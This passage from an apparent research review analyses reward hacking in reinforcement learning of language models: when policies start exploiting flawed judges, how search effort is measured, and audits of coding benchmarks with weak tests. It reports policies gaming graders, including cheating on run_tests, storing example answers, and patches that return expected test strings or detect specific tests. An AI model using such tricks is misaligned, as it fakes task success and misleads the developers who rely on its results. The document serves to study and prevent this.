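Exposure also helps to predict when exploitation starts. Suppose a pattern takes off once it has earned about M rewards, and it earns x rewards per step. It then takes off after about M/x steps, so doubling the exposure halves the wait. The main runs fit this well, with

onset step ≈ 281 / x^1.03.

For the "{" in the example, the formula predicts that exploitation will begin at step 62, with a 90% range from 33 to 117. It actually began at step 40. M is only roughly constant, since the exploited patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. A pattern also earns rewards faster as training makes it more common. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation began earlier than the central prediction but within the 90% range.

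Higher exposure does not always shorten the wait in proportion. In experiments reported in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company Prime Intellect rewarded a model of 1 billion parameters for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest, without telling the model. The reward never failed, so the exposure depended only on how often the model already used the word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at first and in half of them by step 18. "Forgotten" was five times as common at first and took 11 steps to reach half, whereas the formula's logic would predict fewer than four. Prime Intellect estimates that above a starting frequency of about 1%, each doubling saves three to five steps. This would be expected if a word's frequency grew by a constant factor at each step. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which relation is more general.

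In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. This threshold depends on run length, because a longer run gives the policy more time to be rewarded for rarer patterns. The word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of the forest stories at first and in 47.7% by step 100. Exploits can be far rarer than 0.16%, which is about one story in 600, so this result doesn't establish Prime Intellect's conclusion that no pattern is rare enough to be safe.

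### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 cases in the main runs came from hard prompts, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common.

With GRPO, if the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets the advantage

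√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the judges that the policy exploited accepted roughly 21% of answers on hard prompts and 64% on easy ones. The formula gives an accepted exploit an advantage of about 1.8 on hard prompts and 0.7 on easy ones, so it counted about 2.6 times as much on hard prompts.

Rejected exploits matter too, because they get a negative advantage. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)), which is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts other answers. With f = 0.69, the expression is 1.18 on the hard prompts and 0.10 on the easy ones. Multiplying it by the propensity gives a score with an AUROC of 0.993, slightly higher than exposure's. This also explains the one failed prediction among the runs with a blocked pattern. In that run, the judge accepted the predicted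 pattern 30% of the time and the policy's other answers 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage and stayed rare.

The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. Prime Intellect also found exploitation on very easy tasks. Its model had to follow writing rules and earned a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers by step 38 when the model had to satisfy every rule to score at all, by step 47 when only the easiest rule applied, and by step 77 with seven rules and partial credit.

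The two findings are compatible because the rewards work differently. A judge that marks answers right or wrong gives an exploit no more reward than a correct answer, so the exploit gains little where correct answers are common. The hidden reward for "silver" was added to the task score, so when every answer already had a perfect task score, only the word made one answer's reward higher than another's.

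### How a later exploit takes over

A policy may replace the first exploit it learns with another. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the second pattern took off ten steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. At the start, the judge accepted about 21% of all answers, so both patterns did better than average, and "{" spread first because it was more frequent. As "{" filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%, so "{" lost its advantage while "Thought process:", accepted 86% of the time, kept one.

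Lyu and colleagues saw a second exploit become common in six runs, and each time the judge had a higher false-positive rate for it than for the first. But this can only happen if the policy keeps producing the pattern. In another run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the policy's answers, so the first exploit remained. Exposure at the start of training therefore helps predict the first exploit, and the false-positive rate matters more as training continues.

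The grader that produces the better policy can also change during a run. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared a judge trained for grading with the same model without that training, with both reasoning before they answered. A gold judge rated the policy optimised against the trained judge at 803 at its peak. By step 460 that policy's rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy optimised against the untrained judge.

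### Planted biases: discovery and growth

A natural judge has many flaws at once, which makes it hard to tell which one drives a policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that adds one known bias to a judge. A clean judge scores the answer against a rubric, a second judge checks for the chosen feature, and the policy receives

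reward = clean score + 0.5 if the feature is present.

The features were particular words, a tone of good wishes, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and medical questions, with one bias per run. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were good wishes in the instruction tasks and the fixed format in the medical ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

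They separate *discoverability*, how soon exploitation starts, from *exploitability*, here meaning how fast it grows afterwards. To explain discoverability, they use an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful answer has it. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts (step) | Test score after training |
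|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

Within each task, the policy started exploiting biases with higher odds ratios earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning makes features that accompany good answers more common, so the bonus has more instances to reinforce. The explanation is plausible, but three biases per task are weak evidence for it. Wang and colleagues say the relation also holds for other bonus sizes, but their figures are less consistent. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the format bias in the instruction tasks had a higher odds ratio than the word bias in the medical tasks, yet the policy exploited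 it much later.

After discovery, most biases spread quickly, rising by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. It may have spread slowly because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the starting model produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

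The last column shows that an exploit discovered late can do the most damage, so the order in which a policy discovers flaws doesn't show which one matters most. Training with the clean judge gave test scores of 33.3 on instructions and 47.4 on medical questions. In both tasks, the policy discovered self-praise last and ended with the lowest score.

### The training method changes the result

Exploitation also depends on how the developer trains the policy. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three algorithms on models that read images and text. Its deliberately bad grader gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for length. A larger model judged how many of the final answers were exploits.

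GRPO's exploit rate was between 48% and 53% at every model size tested. At 2 billion parameters, this was clearly the lowest rate, compared with 67.2% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different limits on each update, and 67% to 68% for RLOO. At 8 billion parameters, DAPO had the lowest rate, 45.5%, while RLOO had not improved. DAPO's lead over GRPO at that size could be as small as 2.5 points, which could be due to chance in a test of 500 questions. DAPO's 21.7-point drop between the two sizes is more convincing, and it means that a ranking of algorithms from small models may not hold for larger ones.

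Yao and colleagues think GRPO resists better because it divides rewards by their spread within the group, which shrinks the effect of the 5-point prize. Model size also mattered with a less extreme grader that mostly rewarded refusals, where the exploit rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the main evidence against relying on initial frequencies. It reports 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with a built-in loophole, using policies that had not been taught to cheat. In most runs, the policy was told that a function called run_tests would check its code but was not shown the function, so it could write its own version. The paper defines onset as the first step at which the policy cheated in at least half of its answers.

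A policy that cheated more often at the start sometimes took much longer to reach that point. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Sampling more answers or putting easy problems first tended to make it happen earlier. Repeated runs with identical settings also varied, and the median onset of five runs differed from the median of five others by 24% on average.

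Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how likely the policy is to solve each problem, cheat on it or fail. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to learn how a reward on one problem changes behaviour on the others. The simulator then predicted the median onset of cheating for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups, with an average error of 11%. They also used it to help choose four problem orders, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

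Most of this is compatible with the results on exposure, because Lyu and colleagues compare patterns within one run, under one training method, while Deng and colleagues compare different runs. Exposure can therefore be a good guide to which flaw a policy will exploit first, even if it doesn't reliably show which training set-up is safest.

Exposure explains one observation from Deng and colleagues less well. In their second environment, code could earn the full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. Among the programs that did so, ordinary mistaken solutions were fairly common and programs that stored the example answers were much rarer, yet storing the answers came to dominate. This is probably because storing the answers works on every problem, whereas a mistaken solution is specific to one, so rewarding it teaches the policy little about other problems. The exposure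 experiments could not have revealed this effect, because all the patterns planted in them were texts that a policy can reuse on any problem.

### Planted habits and unlisted flaws

The strongest evidence for exposure as a predictor comes from policies that had artificial habits trained into them. In the main runs, worthless answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The three control runs without these answers produced no exploits. This fits the theory, because at an exposure below 0.03, exploits would take more than 10,000 steps to appear if the onset formula held that far outside its data. But it also means nobody has yet shown that exposure predicts which of a judge's natural flaws a policy without such habits will exploit.

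But such habits can arise by accident. The 1.2% of solutions that cheated in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues came from o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not solve a problem. The team kept every solution that passed the tests, a common way to clean training data, and the cheating solutions passed. In a follow-up with 2,000 examples, a larger share of cheating solutions led to earlier exploitation.

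The policy in the exposure experiments was also small, and the runs covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Newer judges have fewer of the listed flaws but may still have some. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model and the largest of the seven judges, rejected nearly all of the planted texts but accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems.

Exposure scores cover only the patterns on the list, so they miss any that nobody has thought of. Searches like those in the previous section can add patterns, which can then be ranked by exposure for a particular policy, but a more capable policy may still invent one that isn't on the list. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, which tried to estimate the frequency of exploits too rare to sample, acknowledges that even with a precise rate for one class of exploit, one may miss a more likely class.

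Reading the policy's reasoning for signs of intent may not fill that gap. EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on exploits and examined 56 exploits it produced early on, all of types not in its training data. In 62.5% of them, the reasoning contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", and the model seemed to have found the exploit by accident.

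## How search effort is counted

All four views measure exploitability relative to some amount of search. Gao and colleagues report the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks, Lyu and colleagues report the training step at which exploitation begins, and auditors report how many edits or attempts an attack needed. To compare two graders, a developer needs to know whether the searches against them were equally strong, which is hard to tell from the usual units.

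| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| n in best-of-n | Samples from a fixed policy | Answers the policy almost never writes |
| KL divergence | How far the policy has moved | Whether it moved towards an exploit |
| Grader queries | Scores the searcher received | How well the searcher used each score |
| Attack attempts | Complete tries by an attacker | The work in each try and what the attacker knew |
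| Training steps | Updates to the policy | Batch size, learning rate and the size of the rewards |

### Converting one unit into another

Search effort is easiest to count for best-of-n. The grader scores each sample once, so n is also the number of grader queries per prompt, and the standard formula uses n to give an upper bound on the KL divergence. For training, the number of queries is the number of steps times the number of answers per step. The main runs by Lyu and colleagues had 300 steps of 256 answers, or 76,800 queries. This differs from best-of-76,800 because each answer is compared only with seven others for the same prompt, and later answers come from a policy that earlier rewards have changed.

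In PPO runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadrupled it. KL divergence grows much more slowly in best-of-n sampling, where doubling n adds less than 0.7 nats.

The number of queries an attacker makes can't be converted into an equivalent number of samples, because an attacker who uses each result to choose the next candidate can reach answers that no realistic amount of sampling would produce. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The best sequence after 1,000 iterations had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, or one in 10⁵⁸², of being written by the language model Llama 2-chat.

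Attempts are an even less precise unit. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which an attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could iterate. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports attacks on four newer benchmarks by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which usually made one attempt per task without the tests and one with them. The paper treats every exploit count as a lower bound specific to the attacker and probes used.

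Some optimisers change the prompt instead of the policy's weights, and developers often limit the number of edits. Wahi points out that this doesn't limit KL divergence, since one line of instructions can change behaviour a great deal. In one production system, a single prompt change raised the share of answers whose reasoning satisfied a judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

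### Equal KL divergence, unequal exploitation

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimisers. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. They note that the measure can mislead because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without adding exploitation, and because a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect.

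A short calculation shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain exploit once in 1,000 answers, and the grader scores it above everything else. Best-of-64 returns the exploit whenever it appears among the 64 samples, which happens 6% of the time, and it moves the policy by about 3.17 nats. A trained policy could spend the same 3.17 nats on the exploit alone. Raising the exploit's probability from p to a, while keeping all other answers in proportion, costs

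KL = a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.001, the KL divergence reaches 3.17 nats when a is about 0.56. At this same divergence, one optimiser returns the exploit in 6% of cases and the other in 56%.

Theorists have studied conditions under which best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning become equivalent as optimisation grows. But *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that this work assumes access to the optimal reward, which a developer with a faulty grader doesn't have.

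A very small KL divergence does limit how much a policy can gain from the grader's errors. If the error always lies within a range of width M, Wahi shows that optimisation can change the average error by at most M√(KL/2). With M = 1, a policy that has moved 0.02 nats can have gained at most 0.1 in undeserved reward on average. At 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 19 samples, the limit is 1, the full width of the range, so it no longer restricts the gain.

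Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another unit of search effort, because both methods try to raise it. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. The proxy score works less well for comparing graders, because each has its own scale. Gao and colleagues had to recentre and rescale their reward models first, and a pass-or-fail verifier's score cannot rise past its maximum, even if the search continues.

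### The arithmetic of rare exploits

Measuring search effort by the number of sampled answers makes the chance of finding an exploit easy to calculate. If each answer independently has probability p of being an exploit, n answers contain at least one exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Exploit rate per answer | Pools of 64 with an exploit | Pools of 1,024 with an exploit | Expected exploits in 76,800 answers |
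|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% | over 99.9% | 768 |
| 0.001 | 6% | 64% | 77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 10% | 8 |

An exploit with a rate of 0.001 is absent from most pools of 64 but present in most pools of 1,024, and a training run would reward it dozens of times. The last column is based on a fixed rate, but training raises the rate of any behaviour it rewards.

By the same formula, a small test that finds no exploits is weak evidence that exploits are rare. If a tester draws 100 independent answers and finds no exploit, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on the exploit rate of about 0.03 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a run of 76,800 answers would contain about 2,300 exploits. In general, finding none in n trials rules out rates above roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.001 takes about 3,000 trials with no exploit. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the later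 search. A hundred attacks by one model on one prompt may all fail for the same reason.

How large a test needs to be depends on the length of the run that follows. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 answers from a starting policy. If none of them followed a given pattern, the pattern's rate would be below 0.00075, or 0.19 answers per step, which is a tenth of the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in their main runs. The test was large enough for 300 steps, but a rarer pattern could still matter in a much longer run. In one run without planted patterns, only five of the policy's 76,800 answers were on the list of worthless answers, and a test of 4,000 answers would miss answers that rare about three times in four.

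These experiments suggest measuring search effort in rewarded exploits instead of steps. In the six two-pattern runs, the patterns the policy exploited first were rewarded at 2.1 to 3.4 times the rate measured before training, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the main runs. Yet exploitation began after 378 to 670 rewards, well within the range for the main runs. With a judge built to accept every answer that lacked a marked final result, exploitation began after about 300 rewards. All the runs used one small policy and GRPO, so the number of rewards may differ for other policies or training algorithms.

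### Estimating rates too low to sample

When exploits are rare enough, direct sampling needs too many attempts to be practical. EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate to account for the change. It started a model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, let the model continue, and recorded how often it exploited the grader. It weighted each exploit by the probability that the model would write those opening words itself, divided by the probability that the process supplying them would produce them. If the model would write an opening once in a million attempts, and half of the continuations from it are exploits, that opening contributes one exploit per two million attempts.

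The openings came from a copy of the model that EleutherAI had trained to write exploits without any reasoning. When this copy was allowed to reason, it produced text that led to exploits but still resembled the original model's style. The original, GPT-OSS-20b, was meanwhile learning other kinds of exploit by fine-tuning, and EleutherAI compared the estimates with direct counts at several checkpoints:

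| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate is also rough, because it comes from two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is tiny by comparison. By checkpoint 100, the estimated probability was above 1, which is impossible. The method fails at early checkpoints because its openings contain deliberate reasoning about exploits, which most early exploits lacked. The few successes also had very different weights, so the estimate depended on one or two of them.

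The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10% from the ten in which it didn't. Openings written by Claude did no better than chance. However, eight of the ten negative cases were easy to tell apart because they came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI has also yet to test the method in reinforcement learning.

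Another approach extrapolates from the most extreme results in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to elicit a bad output, fits a line to the ten worst, and extends it to estimate the risk for a much larger number of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses estimates for known prompts to forecast the worst case among new ones. Both methods forecast how a fixed model will behave on more prompts, so they don't cover a policy that changes as it learns from a grader.

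### How fast the largest error grows

Selection looks for the highest score, so it tends to pick answers that the grader overrates. Suppose the grader's errors on n answers are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Call the largest one X. For any positive number t,

exp(t·E[X]) ≤ E[exp(tX)] ≤ n·exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second replaces the largest term with the sum of all n terms, each of which averages exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

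E[X] ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log n). The true average approaches this bound as n grows. The chance that one error exceeds x is roughly exp(−x²/2σ²), so about one of n errors exceeds σ√(2 log n).

The largest error grows slowly with n. The upper bound on its average is 2.9 standard deviations for n = 64 and 3.7 for n = 1,024, and the exact averages are about 2.3 and 3.2. For best-of-n, log n is close to the KL divergence plus one, so the largest error grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, which is the horizontal axis of the fitted curves.

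A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that if this chance falls like exp(−x^θ), the largest of n values grows like (log n)^(1/θ). The table gives, for several cases, the value that one of n errors is expected to exceed. The last two cases are heavy-tailed.

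| Chance that an error exceeds x | Growth of the largest error | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About exp(−x²/2) (normal) | √(2 log n) | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| exp(−x) | log n | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| exp(−√x) | (log n)² | 17 | 48 |
| 1/x² | √n | 8 | 32 |

### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

Heavy tails matter even more for a policy trained under a KL limit. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a grader's scores are heavy-tailed on the starting policy's outputs, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

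In the third row of the table, the starting policy scores above 10,000 with probability exp(−100). A new policy that does so once in 1,000 answers gains at least 10 points on average and requires roughly 0.001 × (100 − 6.9), or 0.09 nats. One that instead scores above a million once in 100,000 answers gains the same 10 points but requires only 0.01 nats. If scores were normally distributed, even the first of these new policies would require about 50,000 nats.

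If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to its starting point can't have improved much. The score can then rise without limit while true quality stays the same, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but think training would more likely raise the score and the KL divergence together. Catastrophic Goodhart can't happen when the reward is bounded, so a pass-or-fail verifier avoids it but is still open to ordinary exploits.

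Existing reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat and found an approximately normal distribution, although the reward model's scores for random tokens were less clear. Their guided search also didn't find an efficient exploit. Writing the sequence it found in 1% of answers would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

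If the errors are light-tailed and also independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided true quality itself has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues admit that real errors probably aren't independent. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how much depends on this. They assume that correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n at first improves and then fails, with accuracy eventually falling to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

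n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²).

Suppose the means are 2 apart and σ_c is 1. The crossing comes at about 3,000 samples if σ_w is 1.5, and at about 23 if σ_w is 1.8. Best-of-64 is therefore well below the crossing for the first grader but past it for the second.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outputs whose probability has risen greatly. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio. In the earlier example, best-of-64 and the targeted policy both had a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, but their Rényi divergences are 3.5 and 5.7. However, a policy limited to a Rényi divergence of 3.5 could still write the exploit 18% of the time.

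Higher-order Rényi divergences give even more weight to the largest probability ratios, and in the limit only the largest ratio counts. Zhang and colleagues find that best-of-n avoids the severe failure possible under a KL limit because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. In GRPO experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. *Goodhart in the Planner* cites a similar theoretical advantage for χ² divergence, a rescaled version of the order-2 measure.

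### How much search the training data can support

Aouad and colleagues connect search effort to the amount of data behind a reward model. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

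The first limit comes from the budget, and the second follows from the argument about the largest error. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers to that prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. With well-chosen comparisons, the achievable gain matches these limits up to a constant factor, so performance scales as √min(log M, K).

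This gives KL divergence a natural scale. If p is 0.01, then 600 comparisons support about 2.6 nats of useful optimisation and 300,000 support about 8.7. Beyond those amounts, optimisation has no reliable signal. However, the share p is a simplification, and it isn't obvious what value it should take for real prompts.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M fit the results with an r² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Log M fit nearly as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. √log M had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies, at least with clean labels.

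The experiment supports the part of the law that concerns data. It is weaker evidence about how best-of-n compares with training, because Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Their second optimiser, an idealised stand-in for reinforcement learning, reweighted the stored answers by proxy score. Both methods could therefore choose only among the same 8,192 answers per prompt, whereas a trained policy can learn to write new ones.

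### What studies should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that would make results easier to compare. For the grader, they recommend reporting its exact version and settings, false positive and false negative rates, and adversarial probe results. They recommend measuring the error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, because a grader can get worse as its inputs change. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one.

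Under the protocol, training studies should report a gold reward alongside the training reward, results from both the final and the best checkpoint, and the variation between repeated runs. They should also test more than one family of models, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. Finally, they should include comparison runs with random rewards, because random rewards alone can improve some models' scores.

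The protocol doesn't require reporting search effort, which is a serious omission. Without the number of samples per prompt, the number of graded answers and the KL divergence over whole answers, a reader can't tell whether a grader withstood optimisation or was hardly optimised against.

Researchers would need to run several optimisers against the same graders to settle which unit is best. They could plant exploits at known rates, as Lyu and colleagues did, then apply best-of-n, reinforcement learning and a guided attack from the same starting policy, recording effort in every unit. In the best unit, each exploit would take over at the same value whichever optimiser found it. Proxy score did better than KL divergence on this test when Gao and colleagues compared two optimisers, and counting rewarded exploits looks promising within GRPO. A guided attack may fit neither unit, because it can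 succeed with answers that the policy would never write.

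## How large the exploitable region is

A grader's exploitable region is the set of all wrong outputs that it rewards. Its true size would be a better measure than any count of exploits, because it would not depend on who searched or for how long. But once answers run to more than a few tokens, there are far too many to score, so researchers disagree about whether anyone can size the region at all. Those who try report one of four quantities:

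| Measure | Denominator | What can change the figure for the same grader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers that someone generated | Which wrong answers they generated |
| Share of tasks with a weak checker | Tasks examined | The attacker, the number of attempts and the definition of "wrong" |
| Volume around a found exploit | None, so researchers compare it with the volume around random inputs | How far and in which directions they vary the input |
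| Share of attack types that succeed | Types on the researchers' list | How finely the list divides attacks |

### A percentage of what?

Fuzzing studies such as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* divide the number of accepted wrong answers by the number of wrong answers generated. Audits of coding benchmarks often divide that number by the number of accepted answers instead. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 answers that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each answer, an agent wrote new tests of requirements in the task description and kept only those that the reference solution passed. A second agent discarded tests that demanded more than the task did. The new tests refuted 1,545 answers, or 34.4%.

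The same data give quite different percentages with other denominators. The models submitted 8,862 answers in total, and the refuted answers make up 17% of them. If every answer that failed the original tests was wrong, there were 5,920 wrong answers, and the original tests accepted 26% of those.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on the policy. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 26% of wrong ones. If a policy answers correctly 90% of the time, 3% of its accepted answers are wrong. If it answers correctly 10% of the time, 70% of them are wrong. The share can therefore fall because the policy has improved, even if the checker is unchanged.

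Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, reviewed 33 studies and declined to combine their error rates for a similar reason. They also warn against treating every difference from the reference solution as an error. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 patches (proposed changes to a program's code) that reviewers judged correct differed in their code from the developers' own.

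Estimates can depend more on what counts as a wrong answer than on the denominator. Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* compared 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard of the coding benchmark DeepSWE with the reference solutions. Of these, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two language models screened those 542 and agreed that 47 (3.5% of all 1,344) were wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12 (0.9%). Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing answers on the same benchmark, although they examined different models and submissions.

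### Counting tasks with weak checkers

A developer can repair or remove a task whose tests accept wrong answers, so it is useful to know the share of such tasks before training. Rajan estimated this share for the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, using a language model as the attacker. Rajan gave the model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and the model proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran the patches that the model was confident about.

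In June 2026, Rajan reported that 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) accepted a wrong patch. The November revision lowers this to 11 (22.4%), because three of the 14 had accepted only the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. For the revision, Rajan also ran each remaining patch beside the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs and counted a task only if the two behaved differently. One confirmed exploit returned the literal text that the test expected, and another changed its behaviour only when it detected that one of two particular tests was running.

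| Attacker | Tasks with any passing patch | Patch differs from the reference fix | Patch differs on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix (average of three runs) | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

All three rows use the same tests, so the percentages depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. They also rise with more attempts. Each run of Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt from the reference fix found 28 or 29 exploitable tasks, but the three runs together found 35, or 71%. The last column is the strictest, because a patch that differs from the reference fix on some other input may be a valid alternative.

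The sample is also small. Even if the 49 tasks were a random sample, finding 11 exploitable ones would be compatible with a true share of about 13% to 36%. But the 49 were the first tasks in the dataset and came from two of its 12 software projects. The evidence is weaker still for R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. The June figure was 25%, and the revision gives a range of 2 to 4 exploitable tasks out of 16. Two of the four suspect tasks are uncertain because every passing patch seemed to use the same approach as the reference fix, and Rajan had not stored the complete files needed to check.

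The results of larger audits also depend on effort. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) confirmed exploits in 331 of 1,860 command-line tasks (17.8%) after more than 40,000 attempts, an average of over 21 per task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an automated audit flagged 387 of 731 coding tasks for revision, and two later audits flagged 200. The flags also covered faults other than exploitability, such as instructions that didn't match the tests. After the repairs, Rajan attacked 100 of the tasks, once with the tests hidden from the attacker and once with them visible, and confirmed exploits in 23. Another 35 had a passing patch whose correctness Rajan could not determine, so the share this attacker could exploit may be as high as 58%.

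Even a perfect count of weak tasks would not show how weak each one is. A task counts once whether its tests accept a single contrived incorrect patch or half of all plausible incorrect ones.

### Do models score higher on weak tasks?

Rajan's June version offered evidence that weak tests inflate real scores. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models solved the flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. We would expect this gap if models were passing the flagged tasks with wrong patches, but there are several other explanations.

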